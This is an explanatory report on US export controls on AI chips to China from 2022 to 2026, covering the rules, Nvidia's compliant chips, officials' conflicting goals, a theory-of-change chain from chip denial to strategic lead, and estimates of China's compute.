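# What US export controls on AI chips are meant to achieve: goals, causal pathways and tests

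## The chip controls and the idea of a theory of change

The US export controls on AI chips are federal rules that restrict the sale to China of the most powerful AI processors and of the machines, software and parts China would need to make them itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It issued the first of them in October 2022 and has revised them almost every year since, usually to tighten them and occasionally to loosen them. Supporters expect the controls to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and that lead to bring a further benefit, such as protection from AI that escapes its makers' control or an advantage in a conflict between great powers. The controls can bring such a benefit only if each of several intermediate steps succeeds.

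### Why AI depends on a few kinds of chip

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers until the model's predictions improve, and each round of adjustment takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Running the finished model takes more of the same arithmetic. A general-purpose processor does a few of these operations at a time, while AI chips, most of which descend from the graphics processors in gaming computers, do thousands in parallel. People in the field call the computing power these chips supply "compute".

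No single chip can train a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability yet reached, so developers connect thousands of chips in a data centre. The speed of the whole system depends on how fast the chips calculate, how fast they exchange results and how fast memory supplies them with data. Memory is often the bottleneck. High-bandwidth memory is stacked in layers close to the processor. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), it delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, more than 130 times as much as traditional memory, which delivers about 25 gigabytes a second.

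Very few companies can make any of this. Nvidia, a Californian firm, designs most of the leading AI chips. It accounted for 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022, according to a Fubon Securities estimate cited in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). Its dominance is partly due to CUDA, the Nvidia software on which programmers build their AI systems, because customers have to give it up to switch to another maker's chips. Nvidia does not own the factories. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures its most advanced chips in Taiwan, using machines it buys from other companies. The most important machines are the scanners that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the most advanced kind. Three firms (SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States) made essentially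 all the high-bandwidth memory sold in 2023. American companies also dominate chip-design software and several types of factory equipment. The controls depend on the fact that, as a result, no advanced chip factory runs without American technology.

### How an export control works

Export controls of this kind usually set a technical threshold rather than an explicit ban. The October 2022 rule covered chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS expresses the first quantity as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip handles. At 16 bits, 300 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of 4,800. The second condition spared gaming chips, which can be fast on their own but are not designed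 to work in large networks.

Sellers need a licence from BIS to export a chip above the technical threshold to a controlled destination, and BIS decides applications under a published review policy. A presumption of approval means BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse, a presumption of denial means it refuses nearly all applications, and case-by-case review presumes neither outcome. The 2022 rule set a presumption of denial for China. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) records a narrow exception for chipmaking items bound for facilities in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States. CSIS judged that the licence requirement was in practice a ban. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the technical threshold.

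A control on American goods would achieve little if a Taiwanese or Korean factory could fill the order instead. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. For example, if a Shanghai firm designs a powerful AI chip and asks a Taiwanese factory that uses American machines to make it, the chip needs a US licence. A factory that ignores this requirement risks losing its supply of those machines.

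### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022. It covered chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. CSIS described four interlocking layers: China could no longer buy the best AI chips, have its own designs for such chips made abroad, buy the machines to make them at home, or buy American parts to build those machines. For machines that make processors, the threshold was roughly the 16-nanometre generation, which Intel had surpassed with 14-nanometre chips in 2014.

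Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. These were versions of its leading A100 and H100 with the data-exchange speed cut to 400 and 300 gigabytes a second. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so the lower speed was enough to make the new chips legal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap on 17 October 2023. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced the end of the exchange-speed test. A chip would instead be controlled if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new threshold for performance density, which is performance divided by the area of the chip. The density threshold catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could use in larger numbers. BIS also began to require licences for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent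 in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buying branch was located.

On 2 December 2024, BIS announced a package of controls in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The package stopped sales to China of high-bandwidth memory of the HBM2E generation and later, and applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment built outside the United States. It also added 140 companies to the Entity List, which names firms that exporters may not ship to without a licence. By then Japan and the Netherlands had adopted their own restrictions on chipmaking tools.

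On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI diffusion rule, by far the widest of the series. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists its terms: a licence requirement for advanced chips to every country, an exemption for 18 allies and partners, a cap on imports for many other countries, and the first control on the weights (the trained numbers) of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but that month BIS, by then under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule, while keeping the older controls on China.

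Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to fit under the 2023 thresholds. The Trump administration stopped sales of the chip in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* describes this as a short-lived ban. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue from the company's AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

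On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a 25 percent charge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on these conditions:

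- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the number shipped to US customers for use in the United States, so two sales at home make room for one in China.
- The exporter must certify that the sale will delay no American order and will take no factory capacity away from chips for American users.
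- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment before it leaves.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users in China and seven other places, among them Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The testing condition also explains how the government collects its 25 percent. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing on their way to China, and the government charges an import tariff when they do. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), the tariff applies to chips not intended for use in the United States.

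Until late 2026 none of these rules stopped a Chinese company from renting the same chips in another country. Since 2009 BIS had held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips whenever a party to the transaction knows that they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips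 Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share workloads count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer across them. Chips already in place can come under the rule if their owner later turns them over to Chinese customers.

Data centres that were already supplying such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case, and the rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a raised risk of diversion (chips reaching forbidden users). Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the sales monthly. The rule formally repeals most of the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster's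 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS has kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

Congress may soon write parts of this policy into statute. On 3 December 2026 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The version a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January would also let Congress stop an individual licence by joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of chips sent abroad. The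 Match Act targets chipmaking tools from allied countries. American officials would first negotiate with the allies, then impose the controls on foreign firms directly. None of the three bills was law as of 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### What a theory of change is

After four years of revisions, the rules are very exact about chips but much less exact about what should follow once a chip has failed to reach China. Programme evaluators, who judge whether a vaccination drive or a training scheme has worked, fill this kind of gap with a theory of change. This is an explicit chain from a policy to its final goal, with the assumption behind each link and the evidence that would show the link failing.

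The chain starts with inputs, which are the money, staff and legal powers a government commits. Outputs are what the programme directly produces, such as licences refused. Outcomes are the changes that should follow from the outputs, and the final goal is the reason for wanting those changes. An assumption is something that must be true for one stage to lead to the next. An indicator is a measurement that shows whether a stage has occurred. Evaluators compare the indicator with the counterfactual, their best estimate of what would have happened without the policy.

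A policy can produce its intended output and still miss its goal. In 1989 Mexico City tried to clean its air by keeping most cars off the road one weekday each week, according to the last digit of the number plate. Drivers largely obeyed, so an official who counted only the idle cars would have reported a success. But the economist Lucas Davis later compared pollution records from before and after the ban and found no improvement in the air. The number of cars in the city had grown, and many of the additional ones were old and dirty, which suggests that households had bought a second car with a different plate. The policy had assumed that a family with one car idle would drive less.

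The A800 and H800 were the equivalent of the second car. After October 2022, an official who counted legal sales of chips above the technical line would have seen them stop, while Chinese buyers kept acquiring chips just below it. Counting approvals can mislead too. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies in 2026, but about 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong that November because Beijing was restricting imports, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping them. Neither licence refusals nor approvals measure how much compute China has.

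For the chip controls, the chain from rule to goal has four links:

1. The rules reduce China's compute. The measure is the compute gap, the ratio of AI compute available to US developers to that available to Chinese developers. The link assumes that China cannot make up the loss by smuggling, by renting chips abroad or by producing its own.
2. Less compute in China yields a US capability lead, the time in months by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. This assumes that compute is what holds Chinese developers back, and that they cannot cheaply copy what American models can do.
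3. The lead lasts until it matters. There has to be some period in which being ahead makes a difference, and the lead has to survive until then.
4. Someone uses the lead for an end. American developers might spend the months on making their systems safer, or the government might draw on them in a negotiation or a war. A lead that nobody uses in any such way achieves none of these ends.

The whole chain may fail even if each link is likely to hold. If each of the four links had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the chance that all four would hold would be about 41 percent (0.8⁴). These figures are only an illustration, and a policy can be worthwhile at much lower odds if the goal is valuable enough. Strengthening one link can also weaken another. A rule that cuts China's compute sharply this year strengthens the first link, but it gives Chinese firms a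 stronger reason to build their own chips, which could shorten the lead before anyone has used it.

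## What the controls are said to be for, and why critics find the goal unclear

American officials have given several goals for the chip controls since 2022, and some of them require opposite decisions about what to sell. Nobody can test how the controls are supposed to achieve their goal without knowing what that goal is.

### What officials have said

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, stated the broadest aim of the controls on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule. He told a technology summit that the government was giving up its "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For advanced logic and memory chips, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022). Under this aim, a chip no longer becomes safe to sell just because American buyers have something two generations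 better.

Sullivan also said that the restrictions the United States and its allies had imposed on Russia that year had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that controls could harm an adversary and wear down its forces, as well as keep technology from it in advance.

The rule of 7 October 2022 rested on a narrower argument. In its preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) named military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses as its concerns. It said Chinese forces used advanced computing to speed up decisions and logistics and to run radar, jamming and electronic warfare systems. It also said weapons designers used such computing for calculations on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the authorities used it to track citizens. BIS wanted to limit Chinese AI "for uses that are contrary to" American interests,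 not Chinese AI in general.

BIS justified restricting sales to all of China by citing military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. It argued that this policy makes it hard to tell which goods will end up in military hands, so a control aimed only at known military users would miss many of those goods. On this reasoning, the national restriction serves a military purpose. But someone who wanted to hold back Chinese AI in general would have written much the same rule, and we can't tell from the technical thresholds which purpose the drafters had in mind.

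Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, made the broader reading explicit in December 2023, though she gave two different accounts of which chips China should be denied. On 2 December she told a defence forum in California that China could not have America's most advanced chips, as Martin reported in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (2023). If a company redesigned a chip around a threshold in a way "that enables them to do AI", she would control it the next day, according to Fox Business' *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips*. Nine days later she told Reuters, in an interview carried by the Cyprus Mail (2023), that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China" because most of them would serve commercial purposes. She wanted to withhold only the most powerful ones, which China could use to train frontier models. The two statements are compatible if the first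 is read generously. But the difference matters to a company deciding whether to design a chip for China, because it would have nothing to sell there under a ban on anything that lets China "do AI" and a large market under a ban limited to frontier training.

The diffusion rule of January 2025 added further aims. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised its purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while ensuring that countries and companies could obtain the best American models and chips if they accepted certain safety and security measures. BIS therefore wanted to promote American technology abroad as well as control it, and it used access to get foreign governments and firms to accept American security terms.

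Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, at first took a position close to Raimondo's. He said at his confirmation hearing that the United States must stop China from "using our tools to compete with us". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), reminded him of those words in a letter published by the Select Committee on the CCP (2025) on 18 July 2025. By then Lutnick had changed course. According to Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*, he defended the renewed sale of Nvidia's H20 chip on television on 15 July, saying that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack" (the chips and the software written for them). He wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build, so that Chinese companies would keep buying. He called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best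 chip and also tied the sale to a deal on rare-earth magnets, as Newsio (2025) reported. The same day, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said he wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, while keeping their best products at home, according to Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*.

Money became prominent among the stated reasons when Trump approved sales of the H200 to China on 8 December 2025. He mentioned the 25 percent payment to the government and the benefits to American jobs and manufacturing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump OKs sale of Nvidia AI chips to China* (2025). He also promised to protect national security and keep America's lead in AI. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that officials saw the decision as a compromise that stopped short of banning all AI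 chip sales to China.

BIS justified the rule that put the decision into effect in the Federal Register (2026) by the need to maintain American technological superiority and leadership in AI. It exempted the rule from the administration's limits on new regulation on the ground that its "primary direct benefit is to improve national security". BIS thus gave national security as its reason both for tightening the controls in 2022 and for loosening them in 2026. It said the conditions on sales were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. This is a far weaker aim than Sullivan's, since it would be met even if China had 90 percent of American compute.

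In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again by restricting access to rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), committed to promoting the use of American technology worldwide and keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. The rule's preamble, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), similarly refers to foreign actors who use American-based computing power against US interests. Neither passage mentions frontier models. Moolenaar, however, welcomed the rule as protection for "America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Unusually, BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the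 rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

### Six goals and where they conflict

These statements, together with one argument from outside government, come down to six goals. Each implies its own policy on what to sell.

| Goal | What it asks for | What it implies for sales to China |
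|---|---|---|
| Military denial | Keep advanced chips from China's armed forces, weapons designers and security services | Sell only where the buyer cannot pass the chips on |
| Frontier denial | Prevent Chinese developers from training models at the highest level | Sell chips that are too weak or too few for such training |
| Largest possible lead | Keep Chinese AI as far behind as possible | Sell nothing that adds usefully to China's compute |
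| Dependence | Keep Chinese developers on American chips and software | Sell chips somewhat better than China's own |
| Bargaining and revenue | Exchange access for concessions or money | Sell whatever brings the best price |
| Time for safety | Give American developers months in which to make AI safer before rivals catch up | Sell nothing that would shorten those months |

None of the officials quoted above mentioned using the controls to gain time for safety work. The best-known version of this argument comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. This goal is easy to confuse with that of gaining the largest possible lead, because both imply nearly the same policy on chip sales. But once the lead exists, a government that wants to maximize it will urge its developers to keep going at full speed, while the safety argument requires them to slow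 down and give up some of the lead.

Dependence conflicts directly with the largest possible lead, because a chip good enough to keep Chinese developers as customers is good enough to help them. Dependence and frontier denial could in theory coexist if the government found a chip that beats Huawei's best but cannot support frontier training in the quantities sold. Lutnick's remark about the fourth-best chip suggests that he thought the H20 was such a chip. But there may be no such chip. If enough Huawei chips can train a frontier model, then the same number of any chip that Chinese developers prefer to Huawei's can too, and only a limit on quantity would help.

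Bargaining is hard to reconcile with any form of denial. A restriction gives the government leverage in a negotiation only if the other side believes that the government would lift it in return for the right concessions, but it works as denial only if companies and allies believe that the government won't. Elly Rostoum, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, expects export controls to become a more important source of leverage because the Supreme Court has limited the president's power to impose certain tariffs.

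### The H200 decision under each goal

The sale of the H200 shows how much the choice of goal matters. Before December 2025, the H20 was the strongest Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. The H200 is an estimated six times as powerful, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). The memo also cites researchers who calculated that the new policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice as many as the comparable chips its own factories would probably make in 2026.

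Suppose first that the policy had worked as written and the chips had reached their buyers.

The sale would plainly fail by the standard of frontier denial. The H200 is well suited to large-scale training, and Tang and Tran conclude that it helps Chinese firms make up for their shortage of compute. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas puts the largest American training clusters of the time at about 100,000 processors and expects clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 to follow. A million H200s would be enough for two or three of those larger clusters.

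The goal of denying chips to China's military would fare little better. The January 2026 rule relies on the Chinese buyer to screen out forbidden customers. Yet in 2022 BIS justified its restrictions by arguing that military-civil fusion makes it hard to tell civilian from military use. Tang and Tran raise the same problem: a buyer can move chips after import, and a shell company can hide who really uses them. Anyone who accepts BIS's 2022 reasoning can hardly trust the new screening unless Chinese companies have since become easier to inspect, and nothing suggests that they have.

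If the goal is the largest possible lead, the verdict on the H200 sale depends on which doctrine is applied. The sale fails Sullivan's standard because it adds a great deal to China's compute. It is acceptable under the sliding scale he abandoned, because the H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and American customers had already moved on to Blackwell, with Rubin due next. Trump made almost the same argument when he pointed out that the deal included neither of the newer chips. The decision restored the sliding scale, though no official described it that way.

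If a lead helps safety at all, the goal of gaining time for safety work implies the same answer as Sullivan's standard, because more compute in China shortens the US lead.

If the goal is dependence, the sale of the H200 to China looks like a success. Chinese alternatives still could not match the chip in November 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, and developers who build on it also build on Nvidia's software. The sale looks even better if the goal is bargaining and revenue. The US government gets a quarter of the proceeds, and Nvidia could regain billions of dollars in lost business, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Trump also said that the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, responded positively.

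So the same sale fails under four goals and succeeds under two. Then the chips failed to arrive, and several of the verdicts changed.

Beijing let in only small numbers of chips and left the stockpile in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 each, a tenth of one of the 100,000-processor clusters that Harithas described. CNA cites a report that total approvals might stay under 200,000 and that Beijing wanted companies to reserve the H200 for training and run their finished models on Chinese processors. A supporter of frontier denial can therefore be fairly relieved about 2026, but because of Beijing's limits, not American policy. If Beijing lifted those limits, 600,000 chips could move the short distance from Hong Kong to the mainland.

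The results are more disappointing for those who wanted to keep China dependent on US chips. They overlooked the fact that Chinese developers do not decide alone what China imports. Tang and Tran foresaw this problem in February, when they reported that Beijing was allowing some foreign chips in on condition that the buyers also bought Chinese ones, in some cases at a ratio of 70 to 30. They expected H200 imports to serve as a temporary bridge while China's own production grew. Chinese companies would clearly buy more if they could. CNA reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial mainland market at the end of October, three times its price a year before.

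On the revenue goal, the government has presumably collected its 25 percent share on chips that no Chinese customer has switched on, because it takes that share when the chips enter the United States for testing. The sale looks weaker as a bargaining concession, because Beijing has little reason to offer anything in return for access that it is choosing not to use.

The argument over the H20 in July 2025 had been similar. Lutnick defended the sale by pointing to its effect on dependence and to the magnet deal. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), policymakers and security professionals attacked the sale as a danger to America's economic and military edge in AI. The two sides disagreed partly about the facts. Sacks had dismissed the H20 as a "deprecated chip", while the signatories considered it a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI.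 But they would have disagreed about the sale even if they had agreed about the chip's performance.

### What Nvidia and Anthropic stand to gain

The companies that argue about these goals also stand to gain or lose from them. The Chinese AI chip market, nearly all of it Nvidia's, was worth $7 billion when Raimondo spoke to Reuters in 2023. The sums have grown since then. CNA cites a report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the controls, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Dependence is the only security goal for which every additional sale to China counts as progress, so it suits Nvidia best.

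Anthropic, by contrast, has a commercial interest in restricting chip sales to China, because Chinese competitors with less compute are weaker. In a second letter to Lutnick, which the Select Committee on the CCP (2025) published in August, Moolenaar argued that selling China chips even moderately better than its own would undermine American AI developers, and he named Anthropic among them. Amodei may be sincere in arguing that a lead gives more time for safety, but the policy he recommends would also help his company's sales. The 25 percent charge also gives the US government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

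The people who know most about the chips and the models mostly work for firms with money at stake. That doesn't refute anyone's argument, but it is a reason to want claims about the controls in a form that outsiders can check.

### The complaint that there is no single goal

Critics tend to treat three separate complaints as one: that the controls have no single goal, that nobody has explained how they would reach one, and that nobody has said how to measure success. A policy can have one of these faults without the others. Mexico City's driving ban, for example, had a single goal and a good measure of it, but it failed because drivers did not respond as planned.

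Industry complained early that the goals were unclear. The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls* describes confusion among technology and manufacturing companies that peaked in mid-December 2023, after Raimondo's interview about frontier models. Companies had by then spent about five years, under two administrations, trying to work out what the government wanted, and they accused it of moving the goalposts. Firms benefit from a fixed limit that they can design up to, and Raimondo was determined not to give them one, so some of their frustration came from the policy working as intended.

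A more recent complaint, about chip rentals, is harder to dismiss. BIS now maintains that renting controlled chips to Chinese companies has been forbidden since October 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centre owners in South-East Asia had built their businesses on earlier BIS guidance that such rentals were not exports. In the government's view, they had been breaking the law for three years.

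Tang and Tran find it unresolved whether the United States wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or merely shape the conditions under which it develops. Rostoum attributes the confusion to a split between the White House and Congress. She says the White House assumes it can shape China's technological rise but not stop it, while Congress still regards denial as feasible and necessary. She asks whether the aim is to slow China, compete alongside it or make the United States resilient whatever China does.

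One reply is that most policies serve several purposes, and that this doesn't make them incoherent. A fuel tax, for example, raises money and cuts pollution. That reply is fair but incomplete, and Moolenaar's August letter shows how a policy might combine goals deliberately. He wanted to keep China dependent on American hardware, protect American chip companies and limit Chinese AI. To do all three, he proposed letting American firms sell China chips that were at most slightly better than the best it makes in commercial quantities, while capping China's total AI compute, from domestic and imported chips, at 10 percent of America's.

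The formula works only while China makes few chips. Moolenaar cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and he put American deployment that year at about 14 million. If all chips counted equally, the cap would be 1.4 million, leaving room for 1.2 million American chips. But each additional Huawei chip would take the place of an American one under the cap. Once Chinese production reached 1.4 million, American companies could sell nothing, ending the dependence that Moolenaar wanted to preserve. Harithas, using industry data, had projected 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025 together. Counting by performance would leave more room for American chips, because Huawei's are slower. Even so, officials using this formula would eventually have to choose between keeping China dependent on American chips and denying it computing power.

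A second reply is that vagueness can be useful. It can hold a coalition together, since a general who worries about missiles and a senator who worries about jobs can support the same restriction if nobody makes them rank their reasons. It can also keep an adversary unsure of the goal, and there is some evidence that this helps. After Lutnick's remark about addiction, China told its technology companies to halt H20 orders, and its leaders called the comment insulting, according to Tom's Hardware. The word has a painful history in China, where Britain fought two wars in the nineteenth century to keep the opium trade open. Public explanation harms a dependence strategy more than most, because the strategy needs the cooperation of the people it is meant to trap.

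Stating the goal openly weakens a policy of denial much less. China can see that it isn't getting the chips, and Sullivan announced the goal of the largest possible lead in a public speech before the first rule existed. The government could also keep a goal secret from Beijing and still share it with Congress, whose committees regularly handle secrets. Vagueness has not done much to preserve the coalition either. The White House and Congress openly disagree over chip sales, and BIS has told the public which other agencies wrote its latest rule.

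The critics are therefore partly right. The controls can reasonably have several goals, but no administration has ranked them, so an official deciding whether to allow exports of a chip like the H200 can defend either choice.

### The complaint that there is no causal pathway

In 2022, BIS explained how withholding chips would serve military denial. In its account, advanced chips go into supercomputers that weapons designers use to simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight, and without the chips they would do this work more slowly or less well. Any of these steps could be wrong, but each can be checked. The dependence strategy also has a short causal pathway, which has already had its first test in Hong Kong warehouses.

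The unclear goals are the ones that concern AI itself. Harithas says the prevailing belief among strategic planners is that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will found a "hundred-year dynasty". It is unclear how a lead of some months would secure that dominance, or what would stop the runner-up from catching up soon afterwards. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list the aims of the controls as an open research question in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

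The goal is unclear partly because "lead" can mean having the best single model, the largest stock of compute, the most customers worldwide or the armed forces that make the best use of AI. A country could be ahead by one of these measures and behind by another. Sacks was thinking of market share when he spoke of Huawei, while Raimondo was thinking of the best models when she spoke of frontier training. Both could truthfully say they were protecting America's lead, but selling more chips to China improves the American position in market share and may weaken it in models.

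Supporters can answer that a lead is useful without a detailed plan, much as savings are useful before one knows what the emergency will be. Sullivan's speech comes close to this argument when he calls computing a "force multiplier" that strengthens many other fields. The argument is reasonable when nobody can foresee what advanced AI will do. But a technological lead, unlike savings, may lose much of its value before it is used. The controls also have drawbacks in the meantime, including lost sales and a stronger motive for China to build its own industry. Anyone who accepts these drawbacks every year for an unspecified benefit should be able to say at least what kind of event would call for the lead and who would then use it. The complaint therefore holds for the goals of frontier denial and the largest possible lead, because the statements from 2022 to 2026 contain no such account.

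### The complaint that there is no measure of success

Harithas argues that without well-defined measures of success, analysts count whatever is easy to count, and then praise the controls one month and condemn them the next. Tang and Tran similarly ask what the desired end state is and how anyone should measure progress towards it. Sullivan had asked for a lead as large as possible, an aim that has no point at which anyone could declare it met, but he has since written in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington needs "a clear definition of success" in its rivalry with China.

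Supporters have a good answer to people who treat every smuggled chip or impressive Chinese model as proof that the controls have failed. That inference would be reasonable if the aim were to stop Chinese AI altogether, but few supporters claim that. They usually think the controls are meant to slow it. Harithas, despite his criticism, writes that the purpose is to raise the cost of competing until improvised solutions no longer work, and that nobody should expect a perfect embargo. He thinks China can assemble enough chips to keep up for now but will struggle once a single model needs millions of them. If he is right, a strong Chinese model in 2025 or 2026 is weak evidence of whether the controls are working.

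Policymakers have also offered specific numbers. Moolenaar has given a limit of 10 percent. Lutnick has set a target of keeping more than half of the world's AI compute in the United States, which Moolenaar endorsed. The January 2026 rule caps shipments at 50 percent.

These numbers can give contradictory results. Harithas projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI processors and China 4.6 million, or 32 percent of the American total. That would put China at more than three times Moolenaar's limit but still well below the American level, and keeping it below that level is the only goal of the January 2026 rule. Because the average American chip is more powerful, China's computing power would be less than 32 percent of the American total, though Harithas does not say by how much.

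He also doubts that national totals are the right thing to count. He thinks the important question is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to match the Americans. A country with a tenth of America's compute might manage that if it gave most of its chips to a single developer, while a country with a third might fail if it spread them over dozens of companies and local governments. A regulator could therefore meet Moolenaar's target without achieving the goal behind it.

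All of these figures measure compute, the first link in the causal chain. No official has set a numerical target for the later links, such as how many months of delay would count as success, or by what date. Calling the controls a speed bump makes such a target more necessary, because without one, even a delay of a few hours could count as slowing a Chinese company down.

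## How much computing power the controls deny China

The first test of the controls is how much compute Chinese developers can still get. Chinese companies don't publish inventories of their AI chips, so analysts add up what they can trace from four sources:

*China's compute = chips bought legally + chips diverted + chips rented abroad + chips made at home*

This accounting identity holds by definition as long as every chip falls under exactly one heading. It is useful because each American rule acts on a different term. Licences limit legal purchases, investigations limit diversion, the November 2026 rule limits rentals, and the restrictions on memory and chipmaking tools limit what China can make.

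Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and the H20 as about 0.15.

### Adding up the four sources

Each term has its own estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count from April 2026.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
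|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' published accounts |
| Diverted | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | Court cases and press investigations |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Known data centre projects, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
| Made at home | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports of shipments |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

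The estimates for diversion and rentals, which make up about half of the total, have the weakest evidence. ChinaTalk produced both with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records how widely the results spread. The results depend heavily on the assumed inputs. News of one alleged plot, by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, raised the estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000.

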